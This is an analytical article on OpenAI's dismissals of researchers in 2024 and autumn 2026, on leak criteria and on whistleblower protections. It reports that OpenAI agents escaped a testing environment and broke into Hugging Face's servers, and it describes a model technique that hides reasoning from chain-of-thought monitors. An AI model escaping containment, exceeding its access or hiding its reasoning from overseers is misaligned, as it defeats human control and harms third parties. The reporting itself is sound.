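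Her statement that his concerns "did not lead to his separation" contradicts him, but it has more than one possible meaning. OpenAI may mean that no one told him the memo was decisive. Or it may distinguish between his concerns, which it says it appreciated, and the way he raised them. A manager who punished him for bypassing the executives could sincerely believe that the memo's subject had nothing to do with it. In the quoted statement, she doesn't say whether HR warned him for writing to the board, or whether he was dismissed rather than given a lesser penalty because of that warning.

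### Pavel Izmailov

The Information's source said OpenAI had also fired Izmailov for an alleged leak, and that he worked on reasoning. Aschenbrenner's account of his own dismissal doesn't mention Izmailov. The public doesn't know what OpenAI thought he had disclosed, to whom, or whether he had ever raised an objection.

Izmailov does not mention the dismissal in his own biographies. In the one for his 2025 conference talk, *Keynote 6* (Izmailov, 2025), he says he worked on OpenAI's o1 reasoning models and on the superalignment team, then joined Anthropic and contributed to Claude 3.7. He is now also an assistant professor at New York University while remaining a researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic's decision to hire him suggests that it did not consider him a serious security risk, but it may have known no more about the allegation than the public did.

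Aschenbrenner's story is not evidence of what Izmailov did, even though the two names appeared in the same headline. Their cases may have been alike, but Izmailov could also have done something more serious, or nothing at all.

### Was the document a leak?

A company could decide whether Aschenbrenner's document was a leak by considering its written policy, what colleagues commonly did, how sensitive the content was, who received it, and what harm it caused. In his case, these five criteria lead to different conclusions.

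OpenAI's best defense starts with its written policy. Many companies treat every internal document as confidential until someone with authority releases it. Under such a rule, sharing the document would be a leak even if it held only harmless ideas, and Aschenbrenner's own check for sensitive passages would not count as permission. He doesn't claim that a manager approved it. Under a looser rule that let researchers share their ideas as long as they removed the secrets, he would have done roughly what the company asked. Neither he nor OpenAI has publicly quoted the rule he allegedly broke.

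Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI's researchers shared safety ideas with outsiders "all the time", which would support his case if true. He also says that a few dozen former colleagues have since told him the firing was insane, but he doesn't name them, and former colleagues who talk to a dismissed friend are not a neutral sample. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI gave his account some support while criticising the June 2024 open letter on the right to warn. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Achiam wrote that lab leaders had always let staff talk publicly about the risks of AGI, with "just one red line" against sharing confidential information.

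Achiam's description fits a workplace where people talked freely to outside researchers about danger, but it doesn't show that they were allowed to send those researchers internal documents. Still, if Aschenbrenner's colleagues did send such documents and their managers knew, he had reason to think he could too. A company may start enforcing a rule it has neglected, but it would normally tell people first. It would also have to explain why it dismissed this employee and not the others.

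How sensitive the content was depends largely on one line about planning for AGI in 2027–2028. Fortune reported that when OpenAI announced the superalignment team in July 2023, it aimed to solve the problem within four years, or by mid-2027. Anyone who read the announcement could guess that the company thought extremely capable AI might arrive around then. Mowshowitz concludes that planning for AGI in 2027–2028 was the team's official public mission.

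That overstates it a little, because a goal of learning to control very powerful AI by 2027 is not quite the same as a plan that assumes such AI will exist by 2028. A team could set the goal as a precaution. An internal document that used the date as a planning assumption would show outsiders how seriously OpenAI took its own announcement. The second half of the line, about not setting timelines for preparedness, may have been more awkward. If it meant that OpenAI expected AGI within a few years but had set no dates for being ready, the four-year goal had not made that public. This would be embarrassing, and useful to anyone assessing the company's safety work, but it would not help a competitor build anything. We can't be sure what the line meant without the full text.

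The recipients were three outside researchers, whom Aschenbrenner hasn't named. It would matter whether any of them worked for a competitor, had signed a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI, or passed the document on, but asking three people for comments is still very different from giving a story to the press. Gizmodo's *Leopold Aschenbrenner & Pavel Izmailov* reported that OpenAI had fired both men for allegedly leaking to journalists, and attributed this to The Information. The opening paragraphs of The Information's report don't name a recipient, and Aschenbrenner's account doesn't mention a journalist.

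Patel at first thought OpenAI was treating the security memo as part of the leak, and Aschenbrenner corrected him. The memo went to members of OpenAI's own board. Sending them a memo about the company's security could break a rule about reporting lines, but it is hard to call it a leak.

No harm from the document has come to light. OpenAI apparently didn't notice it for more than six months, until it searched his files, which suggests that nothing dramatic happened in the meantime. But this kind of harm can go unnoticed, since a rival who learned something useful from the document would have no reason to announce it. It also seems wrong to require harm before calling something a leak. An engineer who posts model weights on a public website has leaked them even if she deletes the file before anyone finds it.

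OpenAI can make its case from a strict written policy alone, while Aschenbrenner relies on practice, the document's dull content, its small audience and the lack of harm. They are partly answering different questions. Policy and practice determine whether he had permission to share the document, and so whether he leaked anything, provided that some of it was confidential. Content, recipient and harm determine how much it mattered. If his facts are right, the document may well have been a leak under a strict policy but still too minor to justify dismissing someone. By his account OpenAI thought so too, since it told him that it would only have given him a warning if he had not already had one.

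The same criteria could fit a different alleged disclosure, a remark at a party, much better. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy…*, reports that two people say they overheard Aschenbrenner tell Alexandr Wang how many GPUs (the chips used to train AI models) OpenAI had. At the time, Wang ran Scale AI, which prepared training data for AI developers. Both men deny the exchange took place. If it did, Aschenbrenner gave a sensitive number to the head of another AI company, and Goldman's sources say people were taken aback, so it wasn't normal practice either. But he would have shared no document, and a search of his files would probably have found nothing. Goldman adds that the incident had nothing to do with the firing.

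If both stories are true, the search found the less serious disclosure because it was written down. This will often happen when a company looks for leaks in stored files, because a draft that a researcher shares openly from a work account leaves a record for years, while a secret mentioned over drinks leaves almost none.

### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be both versions of the document, the internal one and the one Aschenbrenner sent out. A reader could see whether he had removed everything sensitive and what the line about 2027–2028 meant. The file's sharing history would show who received it and when. The confidentiality policy from autumn 2023 would show whether he needed permission to share it. A sample of other documents that researchers had sent to outsiders would show whether anyone ever asked for permission.

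None of this would establish why OpenAI fired him instead of just warning him. The text of the HR warning matters most for that question. His story becomes much weaker if OpenAI reprimanded him for insulting colleagues, but if it reprimanded him for writing to the board, its statement that his concerns did not lead to his departure becomes difficult to defend. Notes from the dismissal meeting and testimony from the board members who received the memo would also help. Courts have their own tests for punishments with more than one cause, but they would need much the same records.

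It would also help to know what started the investigation. If OpenAI learned in early 2024 that one of its planning documents was circulating outside the company and traced it to Aschenbrenner, then an ordinary leak inquiry caught him. If the company instead started with Aschenbrenner and searched a year of his files and messages until it found a rule he had broken, the discovery means much less, because a search that thorough would probably turn up a breach by almost any talkative researcher. His account suggests the second version, but he may not know what the investigators knew before they called him in.

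Apparently none of these records has become public. Goldman's October 2025 article restated both positions but included no new documents, and Aschenbrenner declined to comment for it. He has since been in the news mainly for his hedge fund, which nearly collapsed in July 2026, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026).

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, was perhaps the best chance so far for internal records to emerge. A former safety employee and one of the board members who had voted to remove Altman testified, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the trial also made public text messages, emails and the private journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, and either side could win without proving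 why the company had fired two researchers. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims.

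## The autumn 2026 dismissals at OpenAI and contact with outside safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three more members of its safety staff in autumn 2026, again over confidential information. The company says Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang broke clear rules on handling such information, but it hasn't publicly identified the rules or the information. All three deny sharing anything confidential outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, an organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine a security incident. Wang says the company told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email.

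Korbak had the job of talking to METR, whereas Aschenbrenner never claimed that OpenAI had asked him to send his planning document to anyone. Korbak's case therefore depends more on what he told outsiders, and how, than on whether he talked to them.

### From July to October

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. The company asked METR for an independent audit. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI, and that both he and Balesni worked on the company's own investigation of the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, although most headlines call all three dismissed employees researchers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News,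 2026) says that METR released a detailed report in late August. OpenAI had also given Redwood Research access alongside METR.

On September 1, The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the concerns it had raised about monitoring. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this chain of thought to check whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. If a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, monitors have less to read. The article apparently drew on details OpenAI had not released, so the company had a reason to look for a source. Korbak, Balesni and Wang deny that any of them was the source.

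CNBC found that all three had also posted on X in September, either calling on labs to "pace the frontier" or drawing attention to safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones, apparently in September, before dismissing them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that the company found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. The chats were on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert.

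The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1. Its first version named nobody, and it later identified the three researchers from anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The exact day of the dismissals is uncertain, but OpenAI probably dismissed all three between September 28 and October 1. In a letter published on Thursday, October 8, the researchers wrote that their situation had changed "last week". OpenAI used the same words the next day, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports. The previous week began on Monday, September 28, and the Journal's story appeared that Thursday.

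On September 29, Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) described emails in which staff worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Nolan adds that OpenAI told more than 100 outside organisations that week about misbehaviour by its agents, and that the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI also found the recording device in its conference room that week. Free Press Journal wrote that the researchers' dismissals followed the arrest of the Saudi engineer accused of planting it, but the FBI arrested him more than a week after the Journal's story. The overlap in timing is no reason to connect the researchers with him.

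### What OpenAI says

In its first statement, OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". It also alleged a pattern of misconduct the same day, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). This counts slightly in the company's favour, because it means OpenAI did not invent the wider accusation a week later in answer to the researchers' letter.

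After the letter appeared, OpenAI gave TechCrunch an internal memo in which one of its research leaders praised the three for their contributions to AI safety and denied that the company had retaliated against them, writing, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." On October 9 OpenAI posted on X that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust", and that it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust".

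A breach of trust is a broader charge than a leak. A company can lose trust in an employee who disclosed nothing, for instance because she kept access she no longer needed or gave evasive answers to an investigator. The charge is also harder to rebut, because an employee may be able to show that a file never left the company but has no comparable way to show that her manager ought to trust her.

OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the three had violated and how the dismissals had come about. Its remarks about outside evaluators are hard to reconcile. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that such sharing was part of it. But Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident. The spokesperson may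 have meant Redwood rather than METR. Or OpenAI may have objected to what Korbak told METR but preferred not to say so because it had invited METR in as an auditor.

Press reports differ about the information involved. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that at least some of it related to the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, while later accounts of the Signal chats refer to model designs. Infrastructure normally means the computers and software on which a company runs its models, not the design of the models themselves. The reports may describe two different disclosures, or one that the reporters' sources explained loosely.

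Either kind of information could both help a rival and matter for safety. Someone warning that a model is hard to monitor has to say something about how the model works, and someone examining how agents escaped from a testing environment needs to know how OpenAI built that environment. An investigator could ask why a safety researcher would need to mention a product launch date or a customer list. That question is much less useful here, because the secret and the safety concern may be about the same thing.

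### What the three say

Korbak says OpenAI never put its reason for dismissing him in writing. He says that the head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He agrees with OpenAI that trust was the issue but denies that he did anything to lose it.

Wang's account involves no outsider. She says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email to help with recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. She says she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive "within minutes". If OpenAI gave her this reason for dismissing her, the early headlines about three people sharing secrets with a safety organisation misdescribed her case. The word "accessing" in OpenAI's first statement fits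 her account.

Balesni wrote on X that he believed the three had lost their jobs "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". The accusation against him seems to have concerned his contact with safety organisations, since the three defend that contact in their joint letter. He was working on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models open to monitoring. The letter describes this as "cross-company work", which could mean work with other labs or across OpenAI's own departments. The three wrote that board members and executives had supported him, that he had kept his managers informed, and that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

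OpenAI apparently gave at least two different reasons for dismissals that it announced together. That isn't suspicious in itself, because an investigation into one leak can uncover unrelated breaches by several people, and "pattern of misconduct" may be a label for all of them. But the label makes it hard for outsiders to judge each person individually. If one of the three did pass a model design to an outsider, the joint announcement is unfair to the other two. Readers had the same difficulty with the news about Aschenbrenner and Izmailov in 2024.

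The former employees addressed their four-page letter of October 8 to OpenAI's own safety bodies and also posted it on X. They deny leaking to The Information or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs authorised. They say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also ask OpenAI to keep its models open to monitoring, to honour its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and to keep letting its safety researchers talk openly with those elsewhere. The memo's author agreed with these recommendations. Both sides therefore say they want outside evaluators at OpenAI, but they disagree about how its employees behaved towards those evaluators.

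Constantin reports that the researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. This can hardly be literally true of Korbak. METR was investigating a break-in that OpenAI had not fully described in public, and as METR's technical contact, he must have told it things that were not public. He presumably means that he shared nothing confidential without permission. If so, the dispute is about what he had permission to share, and his denial doesn't settle it.

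### When talking to an evaluator is the job

An unsanctioned channel is a way of sharing information that the company hasn't approved. The problem may be the recipient, the information itself, or the tool used to send it.

Suppose a lab asks an engineer to help an outside evaluator reconstruct how some agents got out of a test, and sets up a shared folder for the agents' logs. Putting the logs there is plainly part of her job. If the folder is slow and she sends the same logs from her own phone, the evaluator still learns only what it was meant to learn, but a copy is now on a device the lab doesn't control. If she puts the design of an unreleased model in the approved folder, the evaluator receives something the lab may never have agreed to show it. And if she sends the logs to a friend at a different safety group, she has shared approved material with someone who wasn't approved to receive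 it.

OpenAI's phrase about handling information "outside established company procedures" would cover the phone, the model design and the friend, though the harm would be quite different. Sending approved logs from a phone is a security lapse that most companies would handle with a reminder or a warning. Giving away a model design could reduce the company's lead over rivals. The public doesn't know which of these, if any, resembles what Korbak or Balesni did.

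Much of a technical contact's work is conversation, and rules written for files don't help much with that. An evaluator might ask the engineer whether the logs in the folder are complete. If she knows that some are missing, saying so reveals something her managers may not have wanted to reveal, but saying they are complete misleads the evaluator. Referring the question to her managers is safest for her, but an evaluator who hears only what they approve is no longer very independent. METR had only six days, so a contact who cared about the result would have felt some pressure to be generous with information.

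It would help to know what scope OpenAI set for METR's work. If the company gave Korbak a written list of subjects he could discuss and he went beyond it, he committed a breach, even if doing so improved METR's report. If OpenAI only told him to help METR, he had to rely on his own judgement and on what his colleagues usually did, and the company has less reason to complain about his choices.

The letter suggests that the rules were unsettled. It calls the incident and the investigation "without precedent" and says that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". It also says Korbak believed he was acting within the company's policies and norms. That helps his case if a rule appeared only after he had sent the messages it forbade, but less if the rules were merely unclear, since an employee who isn't sure whether he may share something can ask first. The letter makes a stronger claim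 for Balesni, saying that he checked in with his managers.

"Checked in" could mean that a manager read the materials and let Balesni share them, or only that the manager knew he was talking to safety groups. In the first case, OpenAI could hardly dismiss Balesni for the disclosure without asking why the manager allowed it. In the second, the manager approved the contact but perhaps not the documents. Removing the sensitive details himself is not a substitute for that approval. Aschenbrenner had done the same, and OpenAI still objected to one line.

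The date of a message also matters, because METR had finished its report by the end of August. A message sent to METR during the audit is easy to see as work, but one sent three weeks after the report may need another explanation, such as a follow-up question about the findings.

Greenblatt's position is less clear than METR's. He was a researcher at Redwood, which OpenAI had also given access after the incident, so he had a closer connection to the company's safety work than a journalist or a rival's engineer would have had. But permission for an organisation to examine one incident doesn't automatically cover all its staff or every subject they might discuss. If the chats were about the Hugging Face incident and took place during Redwood's access, they look like an informal extension of approved work. OpenAI would have had much better reason to object if they were about Astra's design.

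A company has a legitimate reason to insist on formal channels even with people it trusts. Evaluators work with several competing labs, so each lab will want a record of exactly which of its secrets an evaluator holds. It can then cover those secrets with a confidentiality agreement and ask for the material back when the work ends. The lab can't keep that record if employees share secrets in informal chats. A few careless employees could also make executives reluctant to give evaluators any access.

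The dismissed researchers fear that OpenAI might use their firings to justify ending its work with METR, or to give outside auditors "much more limited access and scope". Nolan points out that OpenAI is separating approved from unapproved sharing just as the industry is slowly starting to invite outside safety groups in. Employees at other labs who work with evaluators will now want written permission to share information, which is probably a good thing. But they may also be more guarded with evaluators, who could miss problems as a result.

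### What disappearing messages show

Signal's disappearing-messages setting deletes each message from the phones of everyone in the chat after a chosen time. According to the published accounts, OpenAI found that the setting was on. If the messages had already gone, its investigators could see that the three had been in touch with Greenblatt but could not read what they had deleted. (Whether an employer may demand to look through a personal phone in the first place is a separate legal question.)

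The setting is evidence of a leak only to the extent that leakers use it more than other people do. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a one in ten chance that an employee leaked. If 90 per cent of leakers and 60 per cent of innocent employees use the setting, finding it raises the chance to only about one in seven. If just 5 per cent of innocent employees use it, the chance rises to two in three. These figures are invented, but they show why OpenAI would need to know how common the setting is among its staff. Safety researchers who worry about hackers and foreign spies may well use it more than most people.

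It would also help to know who turned on disappearing messages. Either person in a two-person Signal chat can do so, and the setting then applies to both. Users can also turn it on by default for every new chat they start. Greenblatt could have turned it on out of habit in his chats with all three, so the shared setting isn't necessarily a sign that they coordinated.

Some patterns would be more telling. If an employee normally kept her messages but turned the timer on for Greenblatt the day after The Information's article, she probably wanted to hide something. But it might have been criticism of her managers, a job enquiry or gossip.

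Deleting messages can still be a breach in itself. Many companies require staff to keep records of their work, and a company that expects questions from regulators may have a legal duty to preserve documents. If OpenAI had such a rule and the three discussed company business in disappearing messages, they broke it regardless of what the messages contained. This may be part of what the company means by mishandling. It would be a real fault, especially during an investigation into a major incident, but much less serious than giving away a model's design.

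There is also an ordinary security reason to use the setting, because deleted messages can't leak if someone steals the phone. A company worried about foreign intelligence services might want its staff to delete sensitive conversations quickly, although it would presumably prefer that they not have those conversations on a private phone at all.

Neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use the deleted messages to show whether there was a leak. Greenblatt is the outsider best placed to know what the researchers told him, so a denial from him carries some weight. It carries less than a disinterested witness's would, because he would be reluctant to admit receiving a lab's secrets and has colleagues and friends in the same small field. Any surviving messages, or notes and emails from around the same time, would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

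### The best case for each side

OpenAI can argue that it was right to investigate because it had just suffered a damaging leak about the design of its newest model. Its investigators found three people who had broken the rules for handling sensitive information, two of whom regularly dealt with outsiders. They also found self-deleting private chats with an outside expert, whose contents the company could not check. It did not have to wait for proof of a theft before taking away access that depended on trust.

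Wang's own account partly supports OpenAI. She still had access to an executive's mailbox after she no longer needed it, and she opened a sensitive message. OpenAI also cannot publish everything it found, because describing a leaked secret in detail would leak it again, and former employees have some claim to privacy. The company had also invited METR and Redwood in, which a firm determined to hide its failures probably would not have done.

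But the need for secrecy explains only part of OpenAI's silence. OpenAI could name the policies that the three allegedly broke without revealing any code or private messages. It could also say whether it suspects any of them of being The Information's source, and whether it accuses all three of disclosing something to an outsider or only one or two. Without these details, nobody outside the company can tell how serious the alleged misconduct was.

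The researchers can argue that OpenAI dismissed them for doing what it had asked them to do. Korbak talked to METR because that was his assignment. Balesni worked on monitoring with the support of executives and directors, kept his managers informed and removed the sensitive details. Wang immediately reported her own mistake, after the company failed to remove access she had asked it to remove. All three had recently spoken in public about AI risk, and two had worked on an investigation that embarrassed their employer. OpenAI dismissed them abruptly, gave at least one of them no written reason, and still won't say what the rule was.

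This case also has gaps. The accounts come from the three themselves, who had an obvious interest in making their conduct look innocent, and someone who had passed on a secret would also claim to have been doing his job. Their public statements about risk are consistent with retaliation, but many people on a safety team make such statements, so an honest leak inquiry that reached the team would probably have caught outspoken people too. Korbak's statement that the reason was the way he communicated with METR does not rule out a real breach in those communications.

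Wang's account is the easiest to check. If it is true, OpenAI should have a record of giving her access to the mailbox, a dated request to IT to remove that access, a log of when she opened the email, and a message to the executive sent a few minutes later. If these records match her account, dismissing her for that one email would be hard to justify, and OpenAI would need to cite other conduct from the alleged pattern. If the request to IT doesn't exist, or if she opened many emails over several weeks, her defence largely fails.

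Korbak's and Balesni's cases depend on documents that are harder to interpret, such as the terms of METR's access, the messages the two researchers sent, and whatever their managers told them. METR could say whether it received anything outside the agreed scope, although it may not know exactly what OpenAI told Korbak he could share.

Nothing OpenAI has said publicly suggests that any of the three acted like Linwei Ding, who copied files in bulk while building his own business. The company hasn't alleged that a payment, a job with a rival or a foreign government was involved. The alleged recipients were people who study AI safety, some of them at organisations OpenAI had chosen to work with. That makes theft for gain unlikely. It remains unclear whether the three were careless, knowingly broke a rule because they thought safety required it, or kept to the rules and lost their jobs anyway.

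### Questions from Congress

Within days of the first report, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand answers. The label was premature, since nobody outside the company knew what the three had shared or with whom, and Nolan reports that a lawyer doubted the law protects disclosures to private safety groups. People who help whistleblowers also took the researchers' side. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, presented the dismissals as a warning against letting AI companies supervise themselves. That argument applies even if OpenAI was right about all three, because the public has only the company's word for it.

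Casar had already led dozens of members of Congress in an August 10 letter to OpenAI and Anthropic about security failures at both companies. OpenAI replied on August 31. Two days later, in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), he said that neither company had been as open as the members had asked.

On October 29 he and nineteen other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. They asked what Korbak, Balesni and Wang had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The answer could show whether these dismissals were unusual. The members wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. That promise would do little to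 settle a case like this one unless it also defined "whistleblower", because OpenAI already says it doesn't fire people for raising concerns.

Much of the letter was about the security incidents. It had eleven sets of questions, with answers due by November 13. According to Constantin, the members wrote that months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The members complained that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned these warnings. According to the letter, OpenAI had stopped training and testing its most capable models and no longer let them use tools. The members wanted the company to keep those models paused until independent oversight was in place.

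The two employees may not have been among the three whom OpenAI dismissed. Their warnings are relevant because they concerned the same general subject, whether people can tell in time what a model is doing. On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the records through its new monitoring systems, they flagged the Hugging Face break-in more than 30 hours ahead. A replay is an easier test than live monitoring because the people who built the monitors knew what had happened. Still, if the result holds up, it suggests that the two employees were right that better monitoring could have made a difference.

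OpenAI was not legally required to answer the letter from members of Congress, and it does not appear to have published a reply since the deadline passed. California's attorney general issued a legally binding subpoena in the week of the dismissals. The subpoena concerns cybersecurity incidents rather than employment, but Korbak's messages to METR were part of the investigation into one of those incidents, so the state may obtain some of them.

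## What employees may lawfully disclose, and to whom

An AI lab in California may not punish an employee for telling her manager or a government agency that she reasonably believes the company is breaking the law. If she sends the same information to an outside safety researcher or a journalist, she usually has no such protection. She may also be unprotected if she reports a danger that doesn't involve breaking the law, though a California statute in force since January 2026 covers some of the most serious dangers.

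### The three conditions for protection

Most whistleblower laws forbid an employer to punish someone for a disclosure only if it meets three conditions. The speaker must belong to a group the law covers, such as employees. The disclosure must concern a subject the law covers, such as a violation of a statute. It must also go to a recipient the law covers, which usually includes government agencies. The speaker doesn't have to be right but generally needs reasonable grounds for the report.

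A disclosure that fails any one condition can lose protection. Suppose a company lies to the state about a safety test, and an employee reports the lie to the attorney general. She meets all three conditions. A contractor who makes the same report may not qualify as a speaker, because California's main whistleblower law covers only employees. If the company reported the test honestly but the test was far too easy, the employee may not have a protected subject, because an easy test may not break any law. If the employee tells a friend at a safety research group about the lie, she has chosen a recipient the law doesn't list.

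An unprotected disclosure isn't necessarily illegal. Most US employees work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. An engineer who tells a newspaper that she finds her company reckless commits no crime and reveals no secret, but the company may be free to fire her. If she reveals confidential information, the company may also be able to sue her.

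### OpenAI's exit agreements

What lab employees can't say depends largely on the contracts they have signed. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal non-public information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, and Saunders points out that it can cover criticism that is true and reveals nothing private. For example, a former OpenAI employee who has signed only a confidentiality agreement can publicly criticise the company for conduct reported in a newspaper, but not if she has also signed a non-disparagement agreement.

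Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to build artificial general intelligence responsibly. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, he says the company asked him to sign exit papers with a non-disparagement clause, and that if he refused he would lose his vested equity, the stake in the company he had already earned, within 60 days. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity's value at nearly $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated it at about 85 per cent or more of his family's net worth. He refused to sign, which left him free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining still barred him from revealing its secrets.

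The news site Vox obtained some of the exit documents. In two cases Vox reviewed, former employees had seven days to accept, according to passages quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Most of them signed, though they had little time to find a lawyer before deciding about what could be millions of dollars.

After Vox's reporting, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones. It also said it had never taken away anyone's vested equity, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT-4o may have 5 new voices*. That may well be true, but a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. Jason Kwon, then chief strategy officer, told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier and that the delay in catching it was "on me".

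Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed the same month, faced a different choice from Kokotajlo, who stood to lose equity he had already earned. Mowshowitz writes that the company offered Aschenbrenner equity worth close to a million dollars if he signed the exit documents, and that he declined. His shares hadn't vested, so OpenAI was offering him something he didn't own in return for his signature, as severance deals usually do.

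### The complaint to the SEC

Lawyers for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers filed a complaint about OpenAI's agreements with employees to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. On July 1, 2024, they wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, urging the agency to act. AP's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* (2024) reports that AP received the letter from Senator Chuck Grassley's office.

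The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17 (*Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). The rule prohibits any action to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such a communication. The main exception is for certain information about the legal representation of a client.

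According to Legal Dive, the lawyers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to regulators. They also alleged that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to the government, and that they had to give up any reward for whistleblowing. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The SEC would not say whether it had received a complaint.

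A company can break the rule without punishing anyone, because the wording of a contract may be enough to discourage a report. In 2023 the SEC fined the investment firm D.E. Shaw $10 million for agreements that barred employees from disclosing confidential information to third parties, with no exception for the SEC. The SEC also fined Monolith Resources $225,000 for making departing employees give up whistleblower awards. Monolith was privately held, so a lab isn't exempt from the rule just because it is too.

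Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on August 1, asking for the revised agreements and for records of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities. He also asked whether OpenAI had granted each request. Any employee who had asked permission to talk to the government would have given the company advance notice of their complaint.

The SEC rule helps with an AI safety concern only if the concern also involves securities law. If a lab tells investors its model weights are safe from theft when it knows they aren't, it may be misleading them, and an engineer can report that to the SEC. If the lab has told investors nothing relevant, the engineer may have no securities violation to report.

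### The demands of the Right to Warn letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2024 open letter signed by Kokotajlo and Saunders, among others, asked companies to commit to more than the law required. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

The letter made four demands. Companies should give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and should not punish critics through their vested equity. They should give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They should support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets. Finally, they should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

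Saunders gives a reason for including an independent organisation, in addition to the letter's argument that the public depends on insiders for warnings. The organisation would have to keep the secrets it received, but it could tell the public that several employees had raised concerns about an issue and that it thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. People would then have a warning from someone who had seen the evidence, without the company's methods being published.

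Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought the letter was a serious mistake. In his reply, which Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that disclosing a lab's confidential information can be "outright dangerous" even when the motive is good. He said the letter would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to decide for themselves what to disclose. He thought a narrower right to discuss risks without revealing confidential material would have been enough.

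Achiam's alternative would leave out many useful warnings. A company can treat almost everything that happens inside it as confidential, including a skipped safety test. An employee who may discuss only public information can say that skipping tests is dangerous, but not that her employer skipped one.

His worry about real secrets is stronger. The letter requires staff to protect trade secrets when they criticise the company openly, but its demand about publishing as a last resort has no such exception. Saunders confirms that this demand covers all confidential information related to a concern, though in his example the employee waits 30 days for an answer and then tells a reporter as little as possible. The employee would also judge whether the company's process had failed, and until an adequate process existed, staff would be free to go straight to the public. A sincere but mistaken researcher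 could publish a dangerous method under those terms and still expect to keep her job.

Mowshowitz sympathised with the signatories but also thought this demand was a lot to ask. He suggested that in an extreme case an employee should break the rule and accept the consequences, and others could then decide whether to soften them. This would discourage careless leaks, but it would also mean that only the few people who can afford to lose their jobs would give warnings.

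### Trade secrets and group complaints under federal law

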